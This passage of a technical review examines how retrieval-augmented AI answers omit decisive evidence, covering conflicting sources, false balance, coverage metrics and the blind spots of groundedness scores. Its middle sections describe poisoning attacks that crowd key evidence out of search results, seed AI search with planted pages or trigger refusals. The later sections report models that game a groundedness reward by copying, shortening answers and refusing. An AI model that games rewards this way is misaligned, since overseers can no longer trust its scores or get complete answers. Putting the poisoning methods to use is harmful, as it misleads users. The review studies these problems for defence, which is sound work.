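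Small models from 2026 still have trouble with disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The models wrote three-paragraph reports, which the researchers split into single claims. For each claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the set of documents that support it and $D_i^-$ the set that contradict it. With $n$ claims, the two scores are

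$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i: D_i^+\neq\varnothing \text{ and } D_i^-\neq\varnothing\}\bigr|\qquad \text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C only from 51.3% to 50.2%, and they raised Qwen's from 53.9% to 55.8%.

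A report that describes both sides of a disagreement can still score badly, because each claim taken alone has documents against it, so this result doesn't mean that half the claims hid a disagreement. The CS-R scores are more informative. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.146, so contradicting documents made up at most about 28% of the relevant documents for a typical disputed claim (0.146 divided by 0.513). The reports mostly stated what the majority of the documents supported.

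When documents conflict, their order can affect which one a model follows, even though order now matters little when only one document has the answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six open-weight models answered biomedical questions from a correct document and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the two documents changed both the models' answers and their confidence in them.

Longer reasoning seems to help. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. In 38% of them, the model without extended reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

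Telling the model where its answer conflicts with the evidence can also help. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, checked the answers against the retrieved documents, and asked the models to answer again with the conflicts pointed out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was given only a general instruction to consider the evidence. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

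### The problem of false balance

Giving every side equal space would keep a system from suppressing minority views, but it would mislead readers in another way. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the search engine Perplexity was asked in September 2025, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone and left out exceptions such as severe allergies, although it had retrieved documents about them. Those exceptions are decisive for the people they apply to. A web page claiming that vaccines cause autism also contradicts the recommendation, but large studies have refuted the claim, so it wouldn't change a competent reader's decision.

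Counting the documents on each side isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The exceptions might appear in one document out of ten, while a refuted claim can appear on dozens of sites that copy one another. One multiple-choice question for Gemini and the other models was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. A model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the conflict check, it switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

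A minority view deserves a mention if it has sound evidence that stronger evidence hasn't overturned and it could change what the reader concludes or does. The later trial in the invented drug example meets this test even if ten older articles praise the drug, but an anonymous post calling the drug a poison doesn't.

A view that deserves a mention may not deserve half the answer, because readers take space as a sign of weight. If nine good trials found a benefit and one equally good trial didn't, giving each side a paragraph of the same length would make the evidence look evenly split. Equal space would also make a web page written in ten minutes seem as important as a ten-year trial, and would use up words needed for warnings.

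Automatic scores can encourage the same mistake. CS-C treats a nine-to-one split like an even one, and both ConflictScore measures give a conspiracy site the same weight as a medical authority. A generator could improve its score by hedging statements that only a conspiracy site disputes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for source reliability. When they had a model assess each document's trustworthiness first, accuracy in one test rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

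Wang and colleagues argue that including misinformation could do more harm than missing a correct answer, so a model may do better to omit uncertain answers. Their aggregator did this to some extent, raising precision while recall tended to fall slightly. This trade-off is reasonable for birth years but riskier in medicine, where most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

A generator can usually include contrary evidence without giving it equal space, by stating how strong it is. "Nine trials found a benefit, but the largest found none" takes ten words and gives the reader a reason to look further. A generator can usually leave out a refuted claim, but if the reader asked about it or has probably heard it elsewhere, the answer should mention it and explain why the evidence is against it.

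## Can someone cause an omission on purpose?

Yes, anyone who can add documents to the collection a system searches can push decisive evidence out of the top-k results without deleting anything. The added documents can all be true. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shifted the answers of five language models this way on contested questions. Live search products also cite pages that vendors planted for paying clients, though nobody has measured how often such pages crowd out decisive evidence.

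### Why limited places are a security problem

Suppose a piece of decisive evidence is at rank $r$, and someone adds $a$ documents that match the question better. The evidence drops to rank $r+a$, and the generator receives it only if

$$r+a\le k$$

If $k$ is 5 and the evidence ranks fourth, two new documents ranked above it are enough to remove it from the context. The evidence is still in the collection, so a developer who checked the index would find nothing missing.

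Attackers can take a larger share of the search results than of the collection, because they write documents to match the questions they expect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), adversarial documents made up 3.1–7.4% of the evidence collections but up to 35.2% of the top-k results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which misleading documents designed to rank highly took more than nine of the top ten places for health questions. GPT-4.1 then agreed with the established answer 26% of the time with one kind of misleading document and 4% of the time with another.

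Those documents contained falsehoods, so the low scores reflect both false and missing evidence. But helpful evidence in the context greatly limited the harm, regardless of its position. Keeping even one helpful document in the top-k may therefore help a lot.

### Falsehoods, refusals and one-sided answers

An attacker who wants the system to state a falsehood may need very little material. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that added five malicious texts per question to a collection of millions and succeeded 90–97% of the time. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records a case on the live web, where AI systems repeated invented facts from a BBC journalist's fake blog post. Fact-checking can catch such an attack because the answer contains a specific false statement that a checker can compare with other sources.

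Other attackers try to make the system refuse harmless requests. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studies attackers who do this by adding one document per question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) classes this separately from other attacks, as denial of service. A refusal contains no claims, so a fact-check finds no error in it. But the reader can see a refusal, like any abstention, and an operator can watch for a sudden rise in refusals.

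The hardest attack to notice makes the system present only one side of an issue. In the invented drug example, a seller could flood the collection with accurate articles about the trial that found a benefit. The later trial and the liver warning would fall below the cut-off, so the answer would omit them, yet a fact-checker would confirm every sentence. This kind of manipulation can also change people's opinions. In an experiment in *FlippedRAG* (2025), researchers skewed answers by ranking documents on one side of a controversy higher. The opinions of participants who received these answers moved toward that side significantly more than a control group's.

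### Who could do it, and who would want to

The access an attacker needs depends more on the collection than on the attacker's aim. A hospital's closed collection is hard to reach without an insider, an upload form or an automatic feed from outside. On the open web, an attacker only needs to publish something. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) shows that research agents often draw on the same few publicly editable pages for many questions about a topic. An attacker who adds text to such a page doesn't need to know how users will word their questions or have access to the search engine or the model.

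Some attacks assume that the attacker knows more. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) raised chosen documents in the ranking for sets of related questions. In some experiments the attacker had full knowledge of the retriever, but the attack remained fairly effective without that knowledge.

Sellers have the most obvious motive. Many companies now pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI search will use them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, notes that optimization and manipulation "share a channel", since helpful rewriting and hostile text both change what the engine reads. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies were spamming a biohacking forum to influence AI answers. These companies gain when their posts crowd out discussion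 of side effects. A political campaign or a firm with a regulatory penalty could gain in the same way.

### What planted pages achieve in live products

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one GEO operation across three Chinese publishing platforms, identifying 3,755 accounts and collecting 466,357 apparent promotional articles from about half of them. On the main platform the typical account had nine followers, which suggests that the articles were meant for search engines and AI assistants. The researchers then asked nine assistants for product recommendations. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages they cited came from the network, though the higher figure also includes genuine coverage of its clients. Eight of the assistants named those clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. These figures don't show that the articles caused the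 recommendations, and clients with more articles were no more likely to be named.

A regulator had penalised a stock-advisory company that was among the network's clients. When the researchers asked whether the company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty. The other six left it out, although it would make most investors hesitate. The study can't show whether the network's articles caused these omissions.

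In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of cause, because they published harmless articles containing invented details that they could recognise later. Eight of ten AI search products cited their articles about a made-up concept within seven days. From a product's first citation onward, 62.9% of answers cited the articles and 32.2% repeated an invented detail. For an opinion topic that already had plenty of coverage, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%.

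The topics differed in other ways too, but existing coverage probably weakens the effect of planted material. If so, subjects with few good sources, such as a rare disease or a new drug, are the most vulnerable. The researchers also paid a vendor $14 to promote a fake research topic, and one product cited a resulting post within an hour.

Tuning pages works less reliably for any particular seller. In a live test with 80 brands, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) found that part of the overall gain in visibility survived, but most individual brands' gains did not.

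All of these studies count what planted pages add to answers. To measure what those pages displace, researchers would have to compare each answer with the one the same product would have given without them, and then judge whether any information lost was decisive.

### Tilting answers with true documents

Yang and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a collection they controlled. Their attacker can add documents but can't alter the retriever, the generator or the existing documents. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, including over-the-counter birth control, standardized testing and electronic voting machines. A language model wrote seven supporting and seven opposing documents for each topic, using arguments from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. The researchers added documents from one side at a time. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents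 and judged that the source passages supported every verifiable claim in them.

The retriever passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an answer of three to five sentences. Another model labelled each answer as supporting ($v_i=+1$), neutral ($0$) or opposing ($-1$). For $n$ answers, the stance score is the average:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

A score of +0.37 means that the share of supporting answers was 37 percentage points higher than the share of opposing ones.

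Without added documents, the score was +0.043. It rose to +0.373 with seven supporting documents per topic and fell to −0.325 with seven opposing ones. These additions averaged 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic, but less than 1% of the whole collection. Even two documents per topic, or 6.4%, moved the score to +0.115 when they were supporting and −0.129 when they were opposing. Scores for models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot shifted in the same directions, although Google's Gemma shifted much less than the others with opposing documents.

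The effect would probably be smaller in a real product. The model was instructed to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse or call them insufficient, so it couldn't warn readers in the usual ways. Yang and colleagues also didn't fact-check the answers written under attack. Answers based on true sources are likely to be true, but generators often drop qualifiers, which can make the answers false.

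### What balancing recovers and costs

The defence in the same study balances the documents by stance, without trying to identify the attacker's. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system gives the generator two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If it can't fill a quota, it searches down to rank 50. The system also tells the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

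The table compares this method with simpler ones at the highest level of attack. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is a standard way to avoid documents that resemble one another. In the last two columns, the first number is for added supporting documents and the second is for added opposing ones.

| How the system chose five documents | Stance score | Added documents among the five |
|---|---|---|
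| Top five | +0.373 / −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Top five, with the extra instruction | +0.256 / −0.291 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 / −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 / −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Balancing | +0.153 / +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |
| Balancing, with the extra instruction | +0.024 / +0.019 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

Most of the improvement came from balancing. The instruction alone achieved little because it can't restore evidence that isn't in the context. MMR let through fewer of the attacker's documents than balancing did, but its answers stayed more one-sided when the added documents were opposing. The answers evidently depend on which documents fill the remaining places, as well as on how many places the attacker takes. When the added documents were supporting, the difference between MMR and balancing was too small to be conclusive.

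Balancing adds little time. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude typically needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16%. Without an attack, the complete method left accuracy and source support about the same and raised the average rating for coverage of relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two human raters also scored its coverage higher, so the method may reduce accidental omissions too.

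A stance score near zero doesn't show that each answer was balanced, because the score would also be zero if half the answers gave only the supporting side and half only the opposing side. Yang and colleagues rated the answers' coverage of the arguments only in tests without an attack, so they can't tell how much of the displaced evidence returned to the answers.

The classifier can also fail in a way that helps the attacker. Two of the added documents argued for electronic voting machines by criticising online voting. The classifier misclassified this criticism as opposition to the machines and put the documents in the two places reserved for opposing documents. The generator therefore received four documents in favour of the machines, all of them the attacker's, and none against. Without the defence, it would have received three of the attacker's documents.

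A fixed quota suits questions on which informed people disagree, and the study used only such questions. On a settled question, it would create false balance by reserving two places for a refuted view. It also does little to protect safety warnings. A warning about liver damage isn't an argument that a drug doesn't work, so the classifier might label it neutral. It would then be one of many neutral documents eligible for a single place.

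### Source limits, provenance and separate searches

Limiting the number of passages from any one source stops a single website from filling the context. It is much less effective against a network like the one in *GEOHunter*, where 188 accounts published articles naming the same bicycle brand. *GEOHunter* recommends treating coordinated pages as one source, which a system could do by grouping copied titles and near-duplicates across sites. This would catch careless copying, but none of the 588 documents in the stance study were near-duplicates of one another. Strict limits per source can also hurt answers to narrow questions, for which one specialised source may rightly supply most of the evidence.

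Provenance, meaning who published a document and how reliable they are, has helped only slightly as a ranking signal. In a small test of ten queries, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lowered the rank of documents from less reliable types of source. The average share of adversarial documents in the results fell from 0.32 to 0.28, but rose for two of the queries. An attacker who faked a reliable source label could avoid the penalty.

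Excluding all user-generated pages is more effective. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that this blocked their attack but made the agents' reports worse. They also found that simple detectors of unusual text didn't reliably find the planted material. None of these measures would stop a drug company from filling the top-k with its own genuine papers from respected journals.

Platform rules have a similar gap. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Anthropic's usage policy specifically mentions seeding AI answer sources with misleading content (Southern, 2026, *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*), but a true article that tells only one side may not count as misleading.

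Searching separately for each side is more promising, because documents on one side can't take the places reserved for the other. The balancing method comes close to this by searching one list more deeply. It keeps the evidence when $r+a\le50$, rather than $r+a\le5$, as long as the evidence is among the two highest-ranked documents on its side. An attacker would then have to add 47 documents on the other side, instead of two, to remove evidence ranked fourth. A fully separate search would also need queries that find opposing evidence, which proved difficult in the TREC contradiction task.

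For warnings, developers could avoid that difficulty by keeping regulators' notices and current guidelines in a separate collection that outsiders can't edit, and reserving places in the context for its best matches. An attacker could then fill every other place without displacing the liver warning, if the retriever finds the warning in that collection.

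## Why do groundedness scores overlook omissions?

A groundedness score covers only the claims an answer makes, so omitted facts don't affect it. The four-sentence answer in the invented drug example gets a perfect score, although it omits the later trial, the liver warning and the guideline. Using the score to train a model can also encourage shorter answers that leave out more.

### Computing the score

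A language model first splits the answer into single claims. A checker, often the same model, then compares each claim with the context and marks it as supported or not. The score is the supported share:

$$\text{groundedness}=\frac{\text{claims that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness this way, on a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the documentation for its testing tools, describes a language model that instead gives a score from 1 to 5. Microsoft scores completeness separately.

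Suppose each of the four sentences about the drug makes one claim. A retrieved passage supports each, so groundedness is 4/4, or 1.0. The answer states two of the five required facts, the benefit and the dose, so coverage is 2/5, or 0.4. With groundedness as precision and coverage as recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times1.0\times0.4}{1.0+0.4}\approx0.57$$

Groundedness scores also reward a system for stopping early. If the context supports $s$ of an answer's $n$ claims, and the checker would accept one more claim with probability $p$, adding that claim changes the expected score from $s/n$ to $(s+p)/(n+1)$, which is higher only if $p$ is greater than $s/n$. Adding a claim to an answer with a perfect score therefore lowers the expected score unless the claim is certain to pass. If the liver warning had a 95% chance of passing the check, including it would lower the expected score from 1.0 to 0.99,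 even though a correct warning would raise coverage from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Two blind spots

Both numbers in the ratio come from the answer, so the score does not count facts that the answer leaves out. The method also assumes that the context is complete and true. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that RAGAS, a widely used version, measures whether a response stays within its context. If the retriever missed the liver warning, the checker has no record of it. And if someone planted a false document, an answer that repeats the falsehood still counts as fully grounded.

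The table shows how several measures rate the same drug answer in two situations. In one, the retriever found all five facts and the generator left out three. In the other, the retriever found only the benefit and the dose.

| Measure | All five facts retrieved | Only benefit and dose retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Citation precision | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
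| Share of retrieved facts that the answer states | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| Context recall | 5/5 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Coverage of required facts | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Comparing the answer with everything in the context, as in the third row, would fix only the first blind spot. It would reveal the generator's omissions but give a perfect score when the retriever had missed the information.

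Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentences they are attached to. It has both blind spots because a document that was never cited can't lower the score. For example, the GE HealthCare system's near-perfect citation score at TREC was unaffected by the contrary papers that its generator never received. Some evaluators also report "citation recall", which is usually the share of the answer's sentences that have adequate citations, so it doesn't measure missing facts either.

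Context recall does look for missing evidence, but in the retrieved passages. Ragas' *Context Recall* explains that the software splits a reference answer into claims and checks how many of them the context supports:

$$\text{context recall}=\frac{\text{reference claims that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the reference}}$$

This score measures the retriever, so it stays at 1.0 when the generator skips the liver warning. It also depends entirely on the reference answer. If the person who wrote the reference knew only about the first trial and the dose, a context with just those two facts would score 2/2. The same could happen if a developer had a language model write the reference from documents that the retriever being tested had found.

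Contrary evidence in the context may not lower an answer's groundedness score. Suppose one trial supports the claim of a benefit, and a later trial, two passages further down, contradicts it. A checker that looks for support can stop at the first trial and count the claim as supported.

### Removing the most important fact

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested the first blind spot. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then make two altered copies of every answer, one without the information most important to the question and one with that information wrong. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the copy with the omission dropped the sentence that named the Apache but kept two sentences about his reputation and his resistance to military campaigns.

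They scored all three versions with FActScore, which works like a groundedness score but checks claims against trusted reference documents instead of a system's own context. The figures are average percentages of supported claims:

| Type of question | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Single answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |

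Removing the key information barely changed the groundedness score, which rose slightly for questions with a single answer. The score for open-ended answers did not visibly change, although they lost about a third of their claims, going from 29 to 20 on average.

### Tests where every relevant fact is known

On most subjects, nobody can list everything a good answer should include, so coverage can only be estimated. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoided this problem by using Formula 1 timing data. Language models received data from a race and explained a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. Software had already computed the checkable facts for each decision, including the laps on which drivers stopped, the tyres they changed to and the time they gained. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the software compared them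 with those facts.

The test sample had 207 cases, with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the results for two of the languages:

| Model | English precision | English coverage | English F1 | Portuguese precision | Portuguese coverage | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
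| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

Santillana emphasises the Portuguese result for Grok, which had the highest precision but covered only 0.46 of the facts and had the lowest F1. Both rankings depend on tiny differences, since Grok's precision was 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's and its F1 was 0.009 lower than Gemini's. Claude's Portuguese result is more convincing. Claude was clearly the least precise model, but it had by far the highest coverage and led on F1 by 0.18.

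The reversal is much weaker in English. Claude and Grok had the two highest precision scores and the two highest F1 scores, but in the opposite order. The main change was DeepSeek's rise from last by precision to third by F1. The English comparison is also less reliable because a content filter blocked about a third of the questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so their scores come from a different set of questions.

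Much of the variation in coverage follows the length of the answers. Grok made about nine claims per answer in English and four in Portuguese, while Claude went from eight to twelve. Grok's coverage fell by almost half, but its precision rose slightly, from 0.878 to 0.887.

The same tests on US weather forecasts gave a milder version of the result, probably because a forecast contains few facts. Grok was the most precise model in all three languages and covered about half of the facts each time. DeepSeek was always the least precise. It covered the most facts in English and Spanish but the fewest in Portuguese, so low precision doesn't always come with better coverage.

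These coverage figures do not measure the rate of omission errors, because the list contains every fact the software could derive, and a reader may not need all of them to understand why a driver stopped on lap 12. The models had no instructions about length, so it was reasonable for them to leave out some of the facts for brevity.

### Asking for every fact

When Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported, their mean coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Coverage rose by about 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini and fell for the other three.

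Most of the drop came from Grok, whose coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the mean fell only from about 0.55 to 0.52. A drop that large after a request for more facts is strange enough to warrant a second run. Santillana reports that failed extractions had sometimes been counted as zero coverage, which briefly reversed a ranking of models until re-scoring corrected it. A scoring error can therefore look like an omission, although there is no evidence that this one caused Grok's result.

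The experiment shows how misleading precision can be on its own. Precision rose for four of the five models and stayed the same for Grok, so a developer who monitored only precision would have concluded that the new prompt was an improvement. Prompts can still help, since instructions to be complete improved the general models in NOHARM.

### High faithfulness without any documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded the answers. Answers from a baseline with no retrieved passages scored 0.978 for faithfulness, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 for answers with retrieval.

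This happened because the scoring software, DeepEval, counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict anything in the context, and an empty context contains nothing to contradict. Under the stricter definition used above, none of the claims would have had support. The problem did show up in the score for relevance to the question, which was 0.287 without documents and 0.658 to 0.701 with them.

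Some faithfulness scores penalize a claim only if it contradicts the retrieved context. If the context doesn't mention a drug's effect on the kidneys, an invented claim about that effect contradicts nothing and passes. Anyone comparing two faithfulness scores should therefore check whether each one requires the context to support a claim or only not to contradict it.

The five retrieval methods also illustrate the second blind spot. Their context recall ranged from 0.775, for maximal marginal relevance, to 0.887, so some found noticeably more of the evidence than others. Yet their faithfulness scores differed by less than 0.01.

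### Readers and supporting citations

In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice missing evidence when they check an answer's citations. Thirty people recruited online each read 15 short answers next to their source documents and decided, sentence by sentence, whether to cite the sentence as it stood. Of the 35 sentences, 15 had only supporting evidence in the sources. The sources contained both supporting and contradicting evidence for each of the other 20, so the correct decision was not to cite them.

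Every participant worked under three conditions, with different answers in each. The table gives the share of correct decisions and the average time per answer:

| What readers saw | Supported sentences | Contradicted sentences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents without highlights | 73.0% | 27.9% | 114 seconds |
| Supporting evidence highlighted | 77.6% | 23.4% | 91 seconds |
| Supporting and contradicting evidence highlighted | 85.8% | 51.9% | 117 seconds |

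When only the supporting evidence was highlighted, readers accepted more than three-quarters of the sentences that another passage contradicted. These highlights saved time but didn't help readers find contradictions, while adding the contradicting evidence roughly doubled their success. Chu and colleagues suggest that supporting highlights make people feel they have seen everything. The study doesn't establish this, because the drop in contradictions caught, from 27.9% without highlights to 23.4% with them, was not statistically significant.

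Human annotators chose all the highlights, so these results represent the best case for each design, and a real system would sometimes highlight the wrong passage. The marking was also strict, since any contradiction made a sentence unfit to cite. Some participants may have noticed the conflict and reasonably decided that the supporting source was stronger, which could partly explain why participants cited almost half of the contradicted sentences even with the conflict highlighted in red.

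In this study, the contradicting text was at least on the screen. A reader who follows the citations in an ordinary RAG answer sees only the cited documents, and so can miss contradicting text in the others.

### Training a model on the score

Developers also use groundedness as a reward in training, so that the model learns to write answers with higher scores. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined what four small models learned from this. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker found support for in the passages. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates for copied sentences and for those the model wrote itself, then

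$$\text{reward}=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

Because $s_c$ is higher than $s_a$, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without becoming more reliable when it uses its own words. It can also raise its reward by dropping sentences that might fail the check.

A model's groundedness score can rise even as it leaves out more. With a standard training method, Qwen3.5-9B's groundedness rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The questions were ambiguous, with several correct short answers, and the share of those answers that appeared in the response fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

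Two common safeguards led to other shortcuts. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the amount of copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled, to 14.7%. With a penalty for copying, the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to count only sentences that the model writes itself, that the passages support, and that add something to the question. This raised the number of such sentences by a median of 46% across the models and test sets. The change removes the reward for saying little, but it doesn't teach a model which facts to include, because a supported sentence about the tablet's colour would receive the same reward as one about liver damage.

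### What the scores are good for

Groundedness scores are meant to detect fabrication, and they do. When Wanner and colleagues falsified the key information, the score fell for both types of question. An operator can also run the check on every live answer, because it needs only the answer and its context. A completeness check needs something more, such as the expected answer that Microsoft's completeness tool requires. In that tool's sample case, a response about a shareholder meeting covers efficiency and financing but omits the expected content, the chief executive's pay, and gets the lowest mark, 1 out of 5.

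The scores are imperfect even at detecting fabrication. Falsifying the most important information lowered FActScore by only five or six points, because one false claim among more than 20 has little effect on an average. Scoring software can also miss claims altogether. One of the racing explanations named a driver and credited him with a swing in the title fight, neither of which was in the data, but it got a perfect score because the software checked only certain types of fact.

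So the reply justifies using a groundedness score, but not treating a high score as a sign of a good answer. A system also needs a coverage score. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition for RAG systems that used both. A language model graded each answer for faithfulness to the retrieved passages, and separately for correctness, which included coverage of the vital facts.

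Reporting precision and recall separately is more useful than combining them, because it shows whether an answer needs more evidence or fewer unsupported claims. An F1 of 0.57 could come from the drug answer, which is accurate but incomplete, or from a complete answer in which 60% of the claims have no support.

### F1 at a fixed number of facts

One proposed repair avoids having to list the required facts by fixing only how many there should be. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, and a complete answer should have $K$ supported claims, then

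$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{S+N}\qquad\text{recall at }K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

and F1 at $K$ is their harmonic mean. This does penalise very short answers. With $K=5$, a single true sentence about the drug would have a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33.

However, it doesn't detect the omissions in the example, because it counts how many true things an answer states, regardless of which ones. The four-sentence answer has a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. If the system adds a true sentence about the tablet's colour, both rise to 1.0, but the answer still lacks the later trial, the liver warning and the guideline.

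The choice of $K$ is another problem. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision* that evaluators have set it to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If all the models write short answers, the target is low and the answers all look complete. A single $K$ also can't suit both a question about a drug's dose and a question about whether to take it.

### Weighting facts by importance

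Plain coverage counts a missing dose as heavily as a missing liver warning. To correct this, Jafari and colleagues propose giving each fact $f_k$ a weight $w_k$ for its importance:

$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[f_k\text{ is stated}]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the question and, separately, on how central it is to the topic. The fact's weight combines the two ratings.

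The result depends heavily on those ratings. Suppose the benefit, the later trial and the liver warning each have a weight of 1, the guideline 0.75 and the dose 0.5. The drug answer scores 1.5/4.25, or 0.35. A judge that favoured facts close to the patient's wording might give the benefit 1, the dose and the later trial 0.75 each, and the warning and the guideline 0.25 each. The same answer would then score 0.58. This second judge would repeat the mistake of a retriever that ranks a warning low because it matches the question poorly.

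The list of facts can also be incomplete. Jafari and colleagues build it automatically by searching for documents on the question and extracting their claims, so the formula leaves out any evidence the search misses. Their results suggest that it missed a lot. GPT-4o-mini's biographies had a precision of only 13.3%, but most of the unsupported claims did not conflict with the evidence. Many were probably true but absent from the retrieved documents. The researchers conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, but on one of their three sets of questions, half of the six models had higher recall than precision.

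Importance weights also have to apply to the required facts, not to the claims in the answer. When Wanner and colleagues scored only the answer's most important claims, removing the key information from single-answer responses hardly changed the result (72.8% to 72.2%), because the removed claim was no longer there to be weighted. When they instead graded facts drawn from the source documents, as evaluators do with vital nuggets, the share of vital facts stated fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

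A stricter version flags any answer that is missing even one vital fact. It flagged 68.1% of the single-answer responses that had lost their key information, but also 54.3% of the originals. For open-ended questions the figures were 91.2% and 87.2%, so the flag hardly distinguished the damaged answers from the originals. GPT-4o had labelled almost ten facts per open-ended question as vital, and few one-paragraph answers contain them all. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. For a medical question, a specialist could supply them by judging which missing facts would change what a patient does.

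## How is an answer compared with an evidence set curated by experts?

To measure coverage, experts list the facts that a complete answer must contain, and an assessor checks which of them the answer states. This method ranks whole systems well but is much less reliable for a single answer, and it detects a missing fact only if the fact is on the list. When researchers used the studies in published reviews as the list, most of the AI search tools they tested found fewer than half of the studies.

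### Building the evidence set

The questions should be ones that real users ask. The organisers of TREC's 2024 RAG track took theirs from Bing's search logs and chose questions that need long answers. According to *The Great Nugget Recall*, they assembled the set shortly before the submission deadline to lower the risk that systems had already been exposed to the test material.

For a medical question, experts can draw on systematic reviews, guidelines and drug labels. Systematic reviewers search for all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance, so their reviews are a good place to find contrary trials. In the invented drug example, a review would supply the benefit and the later trial, the label would supply the dose and the liver warning, and the guideline would supply the drug's status as a second choice. A key built from only one of these sources would lack at least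 three of the five facts.

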